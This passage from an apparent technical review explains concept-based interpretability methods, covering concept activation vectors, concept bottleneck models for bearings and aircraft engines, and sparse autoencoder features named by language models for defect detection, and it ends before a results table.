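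The next step is to assign part of this total to the concept. The layers in question output grids called feature maps, each showing where in the picture one pattern occurs. The method gives each map a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how strongly the CAV points towards it. If three maps contribute 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and have weights of 1, 0.5 and 0, the method credits the concept with 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75. It then uses a heatmap calculated from the same CAV to reduce the credit from places where the concept seems to be absent. In one example, a network had classified a photograph of an ox as a dalmatian, and the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian score.

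De Santis, Campi and colleagues tested their method much as Kim and colleagues had. They trained five networks on photographs of cucumbers, taxis and zebras, adding a coloured tag with the matching letter to between 0% and 100% of the pictures. They then gave the networks pictures with the wrong tags, so a drop in accuracy meant a network relied on the tags. As the share of tagged training pictures rose, accuracy on cucumbers fell fastest, and most cucumbers with a taxi tag were classified as taxis. The estimated contribution of "cucumber" also fell. TCAV scores remained high for both the objects and the tags in all the networks trained with tags, so they did not show which mattered more.

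The networks also made little use of the zebra tag. The network trained entirely on tagged pictures classified any picture without a taxi or cucumber tag as a zebra, and the method correctly gave the zebra tag a contribution of almost zero. But this network relied on the absence of the other tags, which the method can't directly show because it only counts positive contributions from a concept's presence. The contributions of different concepts also can't be added together, because the same activations may count towards both "car" and "wheel". This means an inspector can't use the contributions to check whether a list of concepts is complete.

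### Bearing faults as vibration concepts

Photographs of stripes are easy to find, but it is less obvious what examples of a concept should look like in sensor data. Brenner and colleagues cut some of their examples from brain recordings in which specialists had marked particular events. Concepts linked to epilepsy had higher TCAV scores for the "abnormal" class than neutral concepts such as the patient's sex, as doctors would expect. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Bearing Fault Detection with Vibration Concepts*, Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023) used the physics of a machine part to simulate their examples.

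A ball bearing has balls rolling between an inner ring, which turns with the shaft, and an outer ring, which usually stays still. If one ring is damaged, each passing ball strikes the damaged spot and makes the surrounding metal ring briefly. The number of impacts per second depends on which ring is damaged:

outer-ring frequency = (*n*/2) *f* (1 − (*d*/*D*) cos α)

inner-ring frequency = (*n*/2) *f* (1 + (*d*/*D*) cos α)

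Here *n* is the number of balls, *f* is the number of shaft rotations per second, *d* and *D* are the diameters of a ball and of the bearing, and α is the contact angle between the balls and the rings. With 8 balls, *d*/*D* = 0.2, a contact angle of zero and 25 rotations per second, the outer-ring frequency is 4 × 25 × 0.8 = 80 Hz and the inner-ring frequency is 4 × 25 × 1.2 = 120 Hz. The balls circle the bearing 10 times a second, so a ball passes a given point on the outer ring 80 times a second. The inner ring makes 15 more turns per second than the balls do, so a point on it passes a ball 120 times a second.

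Decker and colleagues simulated each vibration as a regular series of impacts, each followed by a fading high-pitched oscillation, and added noise. In the positive examples for an outer-ring fault, the impacts always came at the outer-ring frequency, while the pitch, the rate of fading and other properties varied. In the negative examples, the impact frequency also varied at random. This was the only systematic difference between the two sets, so the CAV should represent only the impact frequency. For each fault type and shaft speed, the researchers made 200 positive and 200 negative examples, calculated TCAV scores for 100 real recordings, and repeated the procedure with ten different sets of simulated examples.

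Five types of network (LeNet, AlexNet, ResNet, DenseNet and a vision transformer) were trained to classify bearing vibrations as healthy, inner-ring fault or outer-ring fault. The recordings came from two public collections. Researchers at Case Western Reserve University machined faults into their bearings. Researchers at Paderborn University damaged some bearings artificially and wore out others in accelerated lifetime tests, which produce more realistic faults.

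Decker and colleagues first checked whether a linear classifier could separate the simulated concepts in each network's activations. It could do so reliably only in DenseNet and ResNet, so they calculated TCAV scores only for those two. All five networks were still highly accurate on the Case Western recordings, so a network doesn't need to represent these concepts along a straight direction to detect the faults. The other three may use different cues, represent the impact frequency in a more complicated way, or respond differently to simulated vibrations than to real ones.

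On the Case Western recordings, DenseNet and ResNet were almost equally accurate, but DenseNet had higher TCAV scores at every speed and for both faults. Decker and colleagues would prefer DenseNet in practice because its predictions depend more on a relationship that engineers already trust. This is a reasonable tiebreaker, but they did not test whether DenseNet would perform better on new machines. On the artificially damaged Paderborn bearings, most scores for both networks were around or below 50%. The activations distinguished the impact frequencies, but the predictions did not consistently rise as the activations moved toward the correct frequency.

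The most useful result for diagnosis came from DenseNet on the realistic Paderborn faults. Its TCAV score was about 80% for outer-ring faults at both speeds and much lower for inner-ring faults. The network detected 89% of the outer-ring faults (1,013 of 1,136) but only 60% of the inner-ring ones (772 of 1,289). An engineer could take this as a sign that the network hasn't learned to use the inner-ring frequency and that its training on inner-ring faults needs attention. However, the evidence is only two pairs of numbers from one network, and ResNet's results on the Case Western recordings show that a lower score doesn't have to mean poorer detection.

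Decker and colleagues calculated their scores, including the one of about 80%, at the last layer before the output. If only a weighted sum follows that layer, the theorem of Aslam and colleagues applies. In that case, about 80% means that roughly eight of the ten simulated sets gave a CAV that raised the outer-ring score, not that the network was sensitive to the concept on 80% of the recordings.

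Simulation also requires the engineer to know what to look for. *CENDRe* (Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe, 2026) instead automatically grouped similar activations from bearing recordings into concepts. It then traced each concept back through a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, to find which frequencies the concept depended on. The resulting bands included the frequencies that experts use to identify each fault. An engineer still has to interpret the bands, but this approach could reveal a cue that nobody thought to simulate.

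### Which concepts would correct a mistake

TCAV describes a whole class, but engineers often need to explain a single wrong prediction. *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2022) presents a method for finding the smallest set of concept changes that would correct the prediction. If a network classifies a zebra as a hunting dog, for example, the method might find that adding "stripes" to the activations and removing "polka dots" would produce the right answer.

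They began with 170 concepts, including objects, settings, textures and qualities such as blurriness. For each one, they trained a classifier on 100 pictures with the concept and 100 without it, and they kept the 168 concepts that it could recognise with at least 70% accuracy. They scaled each CAV so that adding one unit of "redness" means adding the greatest amount seen in the example pictures. For a misclassified picture with activations *a*, a computer then searches for the weights *w* that minimise

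loss(*a* + *w*₁*c*₁ + … + *w*₁₆₈*c*₁₆₈) + 0.1 (|*w*₁| + … + |*w*₁₆₈|) + 0.01 ‖*w*‖,

where the *c*'s are the scaled CAVs and the loss is low when the network gives the correct class a high probability. The second term penalises every change, which pushes most of the weights to zero and leaves a short explanation. The third, based on the length of *w*, discourages large changes overall. A positive weight means that adding the concept would help, and a negative one means that removing it would.

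The search also has limits that keep the changes realistic. It can't add a concept that the picture already shows, remove one that is absent or exceed the greatest amount seen in the examples. In one test, Abid and colleagues trained a network on dogs photographed either with water or with a bed. Without the limits, the explanation for a misclassified dog beside water included a lack of water. Adding the limits lowered the score for "water".

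Abid and colleagues tested whether the explanations were correct on 20 networks, each with a different planted bias. For one network, every training picture of a dog also contained snow. It recognised 76% of dogs in snow but only 12% of dogs without it. For each network, they took 50 misclassified pictures that lacked the planted concept and checked whether the method ranked that concept among its top three concepts.

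| Method | Planted concept in the top three |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual, all concepts together | 95% |
| Counterfactual, one concept at a time | 91% |
| CoCoX, an earlier counterfactual method | 73% |
| Counterfactual on a network without the planted bias | 4% |
| Three random concepts | 2% |
| Plain sensitivity | 0.3% |

The low figure for the unbiased network shows that the method wasn't simply naming whatever the pictures lacked. Plain sensitivity did worse than guessing, although it uses the same kind of direction. Abid and colleagues note that it was never designed to explain individual inputs. It also measures the effect of only a tiny step, whereas the one-at-a-time version adds each concept by a realistic amount. Since that version reached 91%, the size of the step seems to matter much more on average than searching over all the concepts together. The joint search still made a large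 difference in some cases. When the planted concept was a chair, it succeeded on 98% of the dog pictures, compared with 36% for one concept at a time. The comparison with CoCoX is less certain, because Abid and colleagues had to reimplement it from its published description.

Biases in real data are rarely so extreme. When only about 20% of the training pictures for a class contained the planted concept, the method still found it for most mistakes in the majority of the 20 cases.

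Two medical tests used networks with biases that nobody had deliberately introduced. One network classified skin conditions, and its training data included 259 pictures of allergic contact dermatitis on the lightest skin but only 24 on dark skin. For 23 of 24 misclassified pictures of the condition on dark skin, "dark skin type" was among the three concepts whose removal would help most. The other network detected collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and had been trained only on frontal views. For all 150 misclassified side views tested, the method ranked "lateral view" as the main problem. Abid and colleagues ran this test only on side views, however, so it doesn't show how often the method would wrongly attribute a mistake to the viewing angle.

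The method can only identify concepts in its collection. When Abid and colleagues removed "snow" and repeated the test on the dog network, the top suggestions were "mountain", "car", "dog", "minibike" and "headlight". "Mountain" is a useful hint, but the vehicles would probably mislead someone who didn't already know the answer. On the skin pictures, the method sometimes suggested "water" or "ashcan", perhaps because their CAVs resembled a skin texture that the collection had no concept for.

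## Concept bottlenecks: predictions that pass through named indicators

Concept activation vectors describe networks that nobody trained to represent the concepts, so a network may represent "dent" poorly or not use it at all. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) first predicts a short list of named concepts, then computes its final answer from those predictions alone. The idea is older than deep learning, but *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) showed how to turn almost any modern network into a CBM, given concept labels for the training data.

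### Two stages and a joint loss

Koh and colleagues resize one of the network's layers so that it has exactly one neuron per concept. The layers up to that point, *g*, turn the input *x* into predicted concepts, and the layers after it, *f*, turn the concepts into a prediction, *f*(*g*(*x*)). Suppose a network that inspects cans has the concepts "dent", "scratch" and "glare", and its last layer calculates

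defect score = 4 × dent + 3 × scratch + 0 × glare − 2,

with an alarm above 0. A can with a dent reading of 0.9 and a scratch reading of 0.1 scores 3.6 + 0.3 − 2 = 1.9, so the alarm sounds, mostly because of the dent. If the inspector looks at the can and finds that the "dent" is a reflection, she can set that reading to 0. The score drops to −1.7 and the alarm stops. Editing the output of a probe would have no such effect, because a probe sits beside the network and nothing later in the network depends on it.

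Each training example needs a final answer *y* and a label *c*ⱼ for every concept. In joint training, the computer adjusts both stages together to minimise

loss = task error(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) + λ Σⱼ concept error(*g*ⱼ(*x*), *c*ⱼ),

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. Suppose a network grades a knee's arthritis as 2.6 when the right answer is 3, and two of its concept readings are off by 0.5 and 0.3. With squared errors, the task error is 0.16 and the concept errors add up to 0.34. If λ is 1, the loss is 0.50 and most of it comes from the concepts. If λ is 0.01, the loss is about 0.163, so training has little to gain from correcting the concepts. At λ = 0 the result is an ordinary network whose bottleneck neurons could mean anything.

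Koh and colleagues also trained the stages separately. Sequential training fits *g* first, then fits *f* to the concepts *g* predicts. Independent training fits *f* to the true concept labels.

### Arthritic knees and birds

Koh and colleagues' first dataset had 36,369 knee X-rays, with arthritis grades from 0 to 3. Radiologists had also rated ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The jointly trained model's typical error was 0.418 of a grade, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. The sequentially trained model needed about a quarter of the X-rays to match the ordinary network trained on all of them.

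The other dataset had 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour. The individual labels were unreliable, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird the attributes that most birds of its species had. The joint model misidentified 19.9% of the birds and the ordinary network 17.5%.

The bottlenecks predicted the concepts more accurately. Linear probes on the ordinary network got about 9% of the bird attributes wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck. If the relevant concepts are known in advance and labels for them are available, training the network on them therefore works better than looking for them afterwards.

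A bottleneck can also make a network less dependent on irrelevant cues. Koh and colleagues gave each species its own type of background in the training pictures, then shuffled the backgrounds in the test pictures. The joint model's error was 48.2%, compared with 62.7% for the ordinary network. A concept such as black wings is shared by many species and therefore appears on many backgrounds, so the background is a poor predictor of it. This advantage depends on the choice of concepts and on how the new pictures differ from the training ones.

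### Correcting a concept by hand

To simulate a radiologist working with the model, Koh and colleagues replaced its concept predictions with the recorded human ratings. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. The independently trained model did slightly worse than the others without corrections, but it had the lowest error once all ten concepts were corrected, because its second stage had learned from human ratings.

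Correcting a model's concept readings can also make its predictions worse. When Koh and colleagues trained the knee model with λ = 0.01, its readings matched the radiologists' ratings less well, and replacing them with the true values slightly increased the error. Corrections helped less when the second stage was a single weighted sum instead of three layers, although the two versions were about equally accurate beforehand. Koh and colleagues could not explain why. Since good accuracy doesn't guarantee that corrections will work, anyone who wants inspectors to correct a model should test the effect of corrections separately.

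Correcting the bone-spur reading changes only a number inside the model. The result shows how the predicted grade depends on that reading, but not whether removing the spur would help the patient.

### When the list of concepts is too short

If a can has no lid and the bottleneck has no concept for lids, the bottleneck has no legitimate way to pass that information to the prediction. Two variants address this problem, and *Interpretable Prognostics with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Forest, Rombach and Fink, 2024) compares them on aircraft engines.

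A hybrid bottleneck adds unnamed neurons. The concept error applies only to the named neurons, so training can use the unnamed ones for whatever helps the prediction. This recovers accuracy but makes corrections less effective. If an unnamed neuron also responds to dents, setting the dent reading to 0 removes only part of the dent's effect.

A concept embedding model (CEM) gives each concept a pair of vectors instead of a single number. For every input, the network computes a vector *c*⁺ for the concept's presence, a vector *c*⁻ for its absence and a probability *p* that it is present. The second stage receives the mixture

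*p* *c*⁺ + (1 − *p*) *c*⁻.

If *c*⁺ is (4, 1), *c*⁻ is (0, 3) and *p* is 0.75, the mixture is (3, 1.5). An inspector who confirms the dent sets *p* to 1, and the mixture becomes (4, 1). Training sometimes replaces *p* with the true label at random, so that the second stage learns to handle such corrections. The vectors can hold more than a yes or no. The one for "dent present" might describe the dent's depth, but the one for "dent absent" might carry information unrelated to the dent, such as whether a lid is missing.

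### Adding a bottleneck to a trained network

All of these models need concept labels for their training data, which few datasets have. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead start from a trained network, keep it frozen and learn the concepts from other pictures. They used 50 pairs of pictures, with and without each concept, to calculate a CAV. The reading for concept *i* is the projection of the activations *a* onto its CAV *v*ᵢ,

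reading*ᵢ* = (*a* · *v*ᵢ) / ‖*v*ᵢ‖²,

which for a CAV of length 1 is simply the concept score. A weighted sum with few non-zero weights then predicts the class from these readings. On the bird photographs, an ordinary CBM needed 20 times as many annotations to reach similar accuracy.

A vision-language model can remove the need for example pictures. One such model, CLIP, has an image part and a text part, which turn matching images and descriptions into nearby vectors in the same space. The vector for the word "stripes" can therefore serve as the concept vector for stripes. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took suitable words from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts such as "cats have whiskers". Using text vectors this way works only if the frozen network is CLIP's own image part, and CLIP is less reliable on specialist concepts such as the "blue-whitish veil" of some melanomas.

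When the concepts are insufficient, a hybrid version adds a second predictor that uses the full activations to correct the first one's errors. The table compares the versions that learned their concepts from labelled pictures.

| Task | Original network | Post-hoc CBM | With second predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 everyday categories (accuracy) | 88.8% | 77.7% | 87.1% |
| 100 everyday categories (accuracy) | 70.1% | 52.0% | 68.0% |
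| 200 bird species (accuracy) | 61.2% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Malignant skin lesions (AUROC) | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| Skin lesions from another collection (AUROC) | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the post-hoc CBM comparable to the original model on every task except the 100 categories, but the drops in the first and last rows are also substantial. The result on the first skin dataset is more impressive because it needed only eight concepts. Using CLIP's text vectors raised accuracy on the 100 categories from 52.0% to 60.0%. The second predictor closes most of the remaining gap, but its contribution can't be divided into named concepts, so a good deal of the accuracy on this task is unexplained.

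The short list of weights makes the model easy to edit. If it relies on a dining table to recognise wine glasses, a user can set the dining table's weight to zero, which changes every later prediction. In a user study, such edits improved performance on new kinds of data without retraining.

The weighted sum learns to predict the true classes rather than to imitate the original network's answers, so its weights explain the new model. An engineer who keeps using the original network can't assume that it gives glare the same importance.

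### Concepts found in the network's own activations

A person or a language model may list concepts that the network can't detect. For example, language models have suggested "warm to the touch" for photographs of skin lesions. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in the frozen network's activations. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) applies a similar idea to CLIP and uses a multimodal model to name each concept from the images that score highest on it.

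De Santis, Tong and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 ten images that strongly activated each sparse autoencoder feature and ten that did not, and asked it to name the feature. They treated the name as a guess, so they trained a new layer of ordinary probes to predict the named concepts from the frozen activations, rather than using the features themselves as readings. GPT-4.1 provided the training labels by marking about 1,000 images per concept, selected with the autoencoder's help, as showing the concept or not. A sparse weighted sum of the probes' outputs then predicted the class.

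To compare methods fairly, the researchers counted how many concepts it takes to account for 95% of a decision. They multiplied each concept's reading by its weight and ignored the sign. If the results are 5, 3, 1.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the three largest make up 9.5 of the total of 10, so the count is three. Without a limit on this count, a predictor with hundreds of concepts can recover most of the original activations, regardless of what the concepts are called.

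With an average count of five, the model identified 73.7% of the birds correctly, compared with 76.7% for the original network and 69.1% for the best rival bottleneck. On ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 everyday categories, it reached 72.2%, compared with 76.2% for the original and 62.2% for the best rival. The gap to the original was wider for skin lesions, where the model reached 72.8% and the original 79.4%. Naming and labelling cost about $0.16 per concept, or roughly $420 for the 2,648 concepts used on ImageNet.

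An error on a skin lesion shows how a concept bottleneck model helps with diagnosis. The model classified the lesion as basal cell carcinoma, mainly because of a high reading for "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", which the lesion did not have. Setting this reading to zero corrected the classification. This locates the mistake in one concept, but it doesn't explain why the reading was high, because the layers that compute the concepts are as opaque as before.

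### Four parts of an aircraft engine

Most research on concept bottlenecks uses images. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 100 papers. Over 80% of them used only images, and the review's table lists just two that used time series. Forest and colleagues' engine study is therefore one of the few direct tests on the kind of data that maintenance engineers have.

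Forest and colleagues' models predict an engine's remaining useful life, the number of flights left before it fails. An ordinary network outputs only this number, but these models first predict which of four components is degraded: the fan, the high-pressure compressor, the high-pressure turbine or the low-pressure turbine. The data come from N-CMAPSS, a collection of simulated turbofan engines run to failure under real flight conditions. Each input covers 500 seconds of flight and includes 14 measurements and four operating conditions.

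The simulator also supplies the concept labels. It records how far each component's efficiency and airflow have declined, and Forest and colleagues labelled a component "degraded" once either value had fallen to −0.0015. An airline would have no such record, but when it repaired an engine, it could label the component that had failed. Yes-or-no labels are enough for training, and the model needs no labels once it is trained.

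In the main experiment, only one component failed in each engine. The models learned from 24 engines, and the table shows their average results on 16 others. The first two rows show ordinary networks. The second network reports concepts from a separate output that does not feed into the prediction.

| Model | Error in flights | Concept accuracy | Error after inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 6.79 | – | – |
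| Ordinary network with a concept output | 6.27 | 96.0% | – |
| CBM with yes-or-no concepts | 12.50 | 95.7% | 13.59 |
| CBM with graded concepts | 8.08 | 92.8% | 10.87 |
| Hybrid CBM | 6.65 | 92.9% | 6.39 |
| Concept embedding model | 6.15 | 96.2% | 5.96 |

The yes-or-no model does badly because its concepts leave out the degree of wear. An engine with a degraded fan produces the same four readings whether it has 40 flights left or four, so the model must make the same prediction in both cases. Graded readings between 0 and 1 can convey some of this information, and the two richer designs convey more.

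The concept embedding model had the lowest error, but only by 0.12 of a flight, while its errors on individual engines ranged from 2.75 to 12.26. In a second experiment, it had a slightly higher error than the ordinary network with a concept output (6.37 against 6.23). The bottleneck therefore probably reduced accuracy little, if at all.

A model that always answered "healthy" would have a concept accuracy of at least 75%, since at most one of the four components was failing in any engine. The 96% accuracy is well above that, and most of the mistakes were confusions with the healthy state, which is understandable when wear has barely passed the threshold. When the highest of the embedding model's four readings was used as an alarm, it separated flights before the start of a fault from those after it with an AUROC of about 0.93.

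In the second experiment, which included engines with both turbines degrading, the embedding model's concept accuracy fell to about 84%. For those engines, it usually reported only the more badly worn turbine, so a mechanic who trusted the readings might repair that one and miss the other.

### Updating the forecast after an inspection

Inspecting an engine is expensive, so Forest and colleagues tested a way of correcting concept readings that limits inspections. An inspector checks a component only when its concept reading rises above 0.5. If the component is degraded, the reading is set to 1 for that flight and all later ones, since the component won't repair itself. In one engine, confirming wear in the low-pressure turbine lowered the forecast and brought it closer to the true value.

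On average the improvement was small, about 3% for the embedding model and 4% for the hybrid. It was about 8% on a score that penalises overestimating an engine's life more than underestimating it. The corrections generally lower the forecast, so they mainly help when it is too high. They can't help with a fault that the model has missed entirely, because only a reading above 0.5 prompts an inspection. The inspections were also simulated, and their findings were always correct.

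Both plain CBMs got worse. The graded model probably did so because a reading of 0.6 had come to represent moderate wear as well as the model's confidence. Changing the reading to 1 confirms the fault but erases the information about how far it has progressed.

### Training with fewer labelled concepts

Few operators have labels for every way an engine can fail. Forest and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with fewer concepts, down to the fan alone. The hybrid and embedding models still predicted remaining life accurately, even for an engine in which only the low-pressure turbine was failing. Both models also correctly gave a low fan reading for that engine.

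This is useful for scheduling maintenance but is a problem for diagnosis. The fan indicator reads "healthy", so the forecast of an early failure must come from elsewhere. In the hybrid it comes from the unnamed neurons, which make up 60 of the 64 numbers in the four-concept version. In the embedding model it comes from the vector for "fan not degraded", which evidently also contains information about the engine's remaining life. Forest and colleagues class the embedding model as interpretable and the hybrid as only partly so, but in this test the two differ mostly in where they hold the unexplained information. The graded CBM had no spare capacity for such information, and its fan reading gradually rose to 0.5 although the fan was fine, an example of what researchers call leakage.

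### A single number for wear

Maintenance engineers have long used a simpler summary, the health indicator, which tracks an engine's overall wear with one number. Moradi, Komninos and Zarouchas (2025), in *Constructing explainable health indicators for aircraft engines*, made this number readable in a different way. They trained a small network that can multiply its inputs as well as add them, and pushed most of its weights towards −1, 0 or 1. What remained was short enough to write down:

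indicator = −0.14 *X*₅*X*₁₅ + *X*₈ − *X*₉ − *X*₁₀ − *X*₁₄ − 0.2,

where each *X* is a smoothed and rescaled sensor reading. An engineer can see exactly which sensors matter and in which direction, so there are no hidden activations left to interpret.

Nobody measures "wear" directly, so Moradi and colleagues created the training labels. They assumed that wear grows with the square of time, so an engine halfway through its life has a quarter of its final wear. The data came from C-MAPSS, an older collection from the same family of simulators. They trained on 80 engines and tested the indicator on 20 others. It scored 2.95 out of 3 for moving steadily in one direction, following a similar course in every engine and ending at a similar value.

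However, a single smoothed sensor scored 2.91, so most of the achievement is the readable equation. The smoothing fits a curve to each sensor's record, apparently including data from later flights that a live system would not yet have. On raw data, the score was 2.74 and the equation had many more terms.

Moradi and colleagues also produced a health indicator equation for engines with two possible failure modes. Its value shows how close an engine is to failure, but not which of the two modes is responsible. That is enough to decide when to take the engine out of service. Deciding which spare part to order requires component readings, like the four concepts of Forest and colleagues, and these need labels for the components.

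### Engine models since 2024

Later work has continued to separate the two questions. Rezazadeh, Lamanna and colleagues (2026), in *Degradation mode identification and remaining useful life prediction*, combine both tasks in one framework. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) adds a diagnostic layer with a state for each component, because the hidden activations of ordinary forecasting networks commonly track remaining life rather than the condition of any particular part. It also points out that an engine provides fewer independent measurements than the ten numbers needed to describe the health of its modules. Different combinations of wear can therefore produce the same readings, whatever the network's design. This may partly explain why Forest and colleagues' models confused the two turbines.

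Sensor readings change with altitude, speed and throttle as well as wear. *Liquid Latent State Dynamics for Interpretable Turbofan Degradation Modeling* (2026) therefore divides the hidden state into one part for degradation and another for operating conditions. The forecast of remaining life uses only the degradation part, and training penalises correlation between that part and the operating settings. The separation is incomplete because the part for operating conditions still contains some information about degradation.

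## Sparse features named by a language model

Most concept bottlenecks start from a list of concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a set of directions from the activations alone, and a person or a language model names them afterwards. Researchers call each learned direction, together with its strength on a given input, a feature.

### Describing a vector with a few directions

An SAE can have more features than its input has numbers, unlike the autoencoders that compress sensor data to a few numbers, but only a few of its features can be active at once. Peng and colleagues explain this design by noting that a single picture contains only a few of the many concepts found in a large collection of pictures.

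The SAE that De Santis and colleagues used on photographs of manufactured goods takes two lines:

*h* = TopK(ReLU(*W*′*r*))

reconstruction = *Wh*

Here *r* is the original vector, each column of *W* is a direction of length 1, and *W*′ is *W* with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying *W*′ by *r* gives one weighted sum per direction, which measures how far *r* points that way. ReLU replaces negative sums with zero, and TopK keeps the *k* largest and sets the rest to zero. The result, *h*, contains the strength of each feature. The SAE multiplies each direction by its strength and adds the results to get the rebuilt vector, *Wh*. Training adjusts *W* to minimize the squared difference between *r* and *Wh*.

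Limiting the number of active features gives the directions a chance of matching concepts. Suppose *r* has two numbers, and every photograph shows either glare, which gives (4, 0), or a scratch, which gives (0, 3). The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuild both perfectly. Without the ReLU and TopK steps, so would (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), because any two perpendicular directions can describe every point in a plane. Training would then not favour the pair that separates glare from scratches. If only one feature can be active, the second pair can no longer rebuild both exactly. Its closest match for glare is a strength of 2.83 along (0.71, 0.71), which rebuilds (2, 2) instead of (4, 0).

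Earlier SAEs encouraged sparsity by penalising the total strength of the features, which also weakened features that should have stayed strong. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) avoided this by using TopK, which fixes the number of active features. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of their features died, meaning that they stopped responding to any input during training. To prevent this, they started each feature with the same direction for reading activations and for rebuilding them, and added a training term that made dead features reconstruct what the live ones had missed. In their largest SAE, with 16 million features trained on the activations of GPT-4, only 7% were dead.

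Even an SAE of that size loses information. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the quality of its predictions fell to about the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. Even a perfect reconstruction wouldn't prove that the features are meaningful. With unlimited features, an SAE could store a separate direction for every possible activation and reconstruct each one perfectly without finding any structure.

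### Asking for a name and testing it

An SAE can have millions of features, too many for people to name by hand. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) automated the naming for language model features. They prompted Llama 3.1 70B to describe each feature from 40 short passages that activated it, with the active words marked and their activation strengths listed. Other set-ups also include inputs that leave the feature inactive, so that the description can reflect what distinguishes the two groups.

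The next step is to test the description. A language model receives only the description and some new passages, and predicts which passages activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues call this detection. In a related test called fuzzing, the model receives passages with certain words marked and judges whether those words activate the feature. A description that names the right word but the wrong context can pass fuzzing and do worse on detection, so it helps to use both. Across 81 features, the rank correlation with people's ratings of the descriptions was 0.69 for fuzzing scores and 0.59 for detection scores.

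The name given to a feature depends on which example passages the language model is given. If it is given only the passages with the highest activations, its description tends to be precise but too narrow, missing many weaker activations. Using passages from the whole range of activation strengths covers more cases but sometimes produces a description too vague to be useful.

The inactive passages matter just as much when testing a description. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the description "stop" received a high score. Suppose a test mixes 100 active passages with 100 random ones. Hardly any random passage contains "stop", so the description separates the two groups almost perfectly. If the inactive passages all mention bus stops or stop signs instead, the description wrongly predicts that the feature is active in every one.

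The problem is worse when features are rarely active. Paulo and colleagues note that a typical feature is active in fewer than one in 10,000 passages. A description that matches every active passage and 1% of inactive ones would be right 99.5% of the time on a balanced test. But in a million ordinary passages, it would match fewer than 100 active ones and about 10,000 inactive ones.

Some features are easier to name by their effects than by the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one that made the model produce words about reputation, but the passages that activated it had no simple theme. Its detection score was only 0.6, where guessing gives 0.5. They therefore also scored descriptions by strengthening a feature while the model wrote and checking whether the resulting text made the description more likely. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on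 this test. More recently, *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) used an agent to name features by proposing a description, testing it against the feature's real activations and revising it.

### Distance to the nearest normal patch

De Santis and colleagues applied an SAE to PatchCore, the detector by Roth and colleagues that compares the activation vector of each patch with a memory bank of vectors from normal pictures. PatchCore needs no pictures of defects, but its memory bank can become very large. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) gives a typical size of about 200,000 vectors for 200 to 300 pictures with 784 patches each.

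Searching all these vectors for every new patch would be slow, so PatchCore keeps a subset. It repeatedly adds the vector farthest from those already chosen. A random subset would consist mostly of common patches and might omit a rare but normal one, such as the seam of a can, which would then look like a defect. De Santis and colleagues kept a tenth of the vectors.

A picture's score is the largest distance from any of its patches to the nearest stored vector. The method increases this score if the matching normal patch is itself unusual. It reached an AUROC of 0.996 on MVTec AD, a standard collection with 15 categories.

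The distance measures how unusual a patch is but not in what way, so De Santis and colleagues trained their SAE on the difference, *r* = patch − nearest normal patch.

### Taking the glare out of a score

Suppose a scratched can lies under a bright lamp. Compared with the nearest normal patch, the glare adds 4 in one direction and the scratch adds 3 in a perpendicular direction, so the distance is √(4² + 3²) = 5. Removing the glare feature reduces the distance to 3.

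This may change which cans the detector ranks as defective. A good can with the same glare scores 4, while a can with the same scratch and no glare scores only 3, so the detector ranks the good can as more defective. Removing the glare feature changes their scores to 0 and 3. Doubling the scratch feature instead would give 4 and 6, also in the right order.

Real features are rarely perpendicular, but removing a single feature of strength *h* still lowers the squared distance by exactly *h*², because this SAE uses the same directions of length 1 to read and rebuild. In the example, 25 − 16 = 9. Removing one feature therefore can't make a patch look further from its normal match.

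De Santis and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each product category, with the 64 features and limit of four described earlier. The training pictures came from a small calibration set, typically about 20 pictures, half normal and half defective. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, a multimodal model from OpenAI, to name each feature. For each one, they showed it a grid of normal pictures, a group of patches where the feature was most active, and a group where it was inactive. They chose the inactive patches that most resembled the active ones, which makes it harder for a vague description to fit.

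GPT-5.6 Sol also labelled each feature as "anomaly", "distractor" or "uncertain". On average, it labelled 22 of the features in a category as anomalies, 41 as distractors and fewer than one as uncertain. The anomalies included "bent or misaligned header pins" and "excess solder blobs or solder bridging on PCB components", and the distractors included "dark smudge or stain on the background fabric". Labelling one category cost about $3.

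The researchers then set the distractors to zero, multiplied the anomaly features by a factor between 1 and 5, and ran PatchCore again on the edited patches. They chose each category's factor by AUROC on the calibration set. The SAE had rebuilt the differences only roughly, with an average cosine similarity to the originals of about 0.51 on test pictures, where 1 would mean the same direction. They added back what it had missed, unchanged, because that part might contain defects that didn't occur in the calibration pictures.

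### How much the labels helped

The main test covered 40 categories from four collections. Three more came from RobustAD, which has photographs of circuit boards, metal parts and piled bags taken under real changes of lighting, pose and background. The features, labels and factors came from pictures taken under the original conditions. The table shows the average AUROC.

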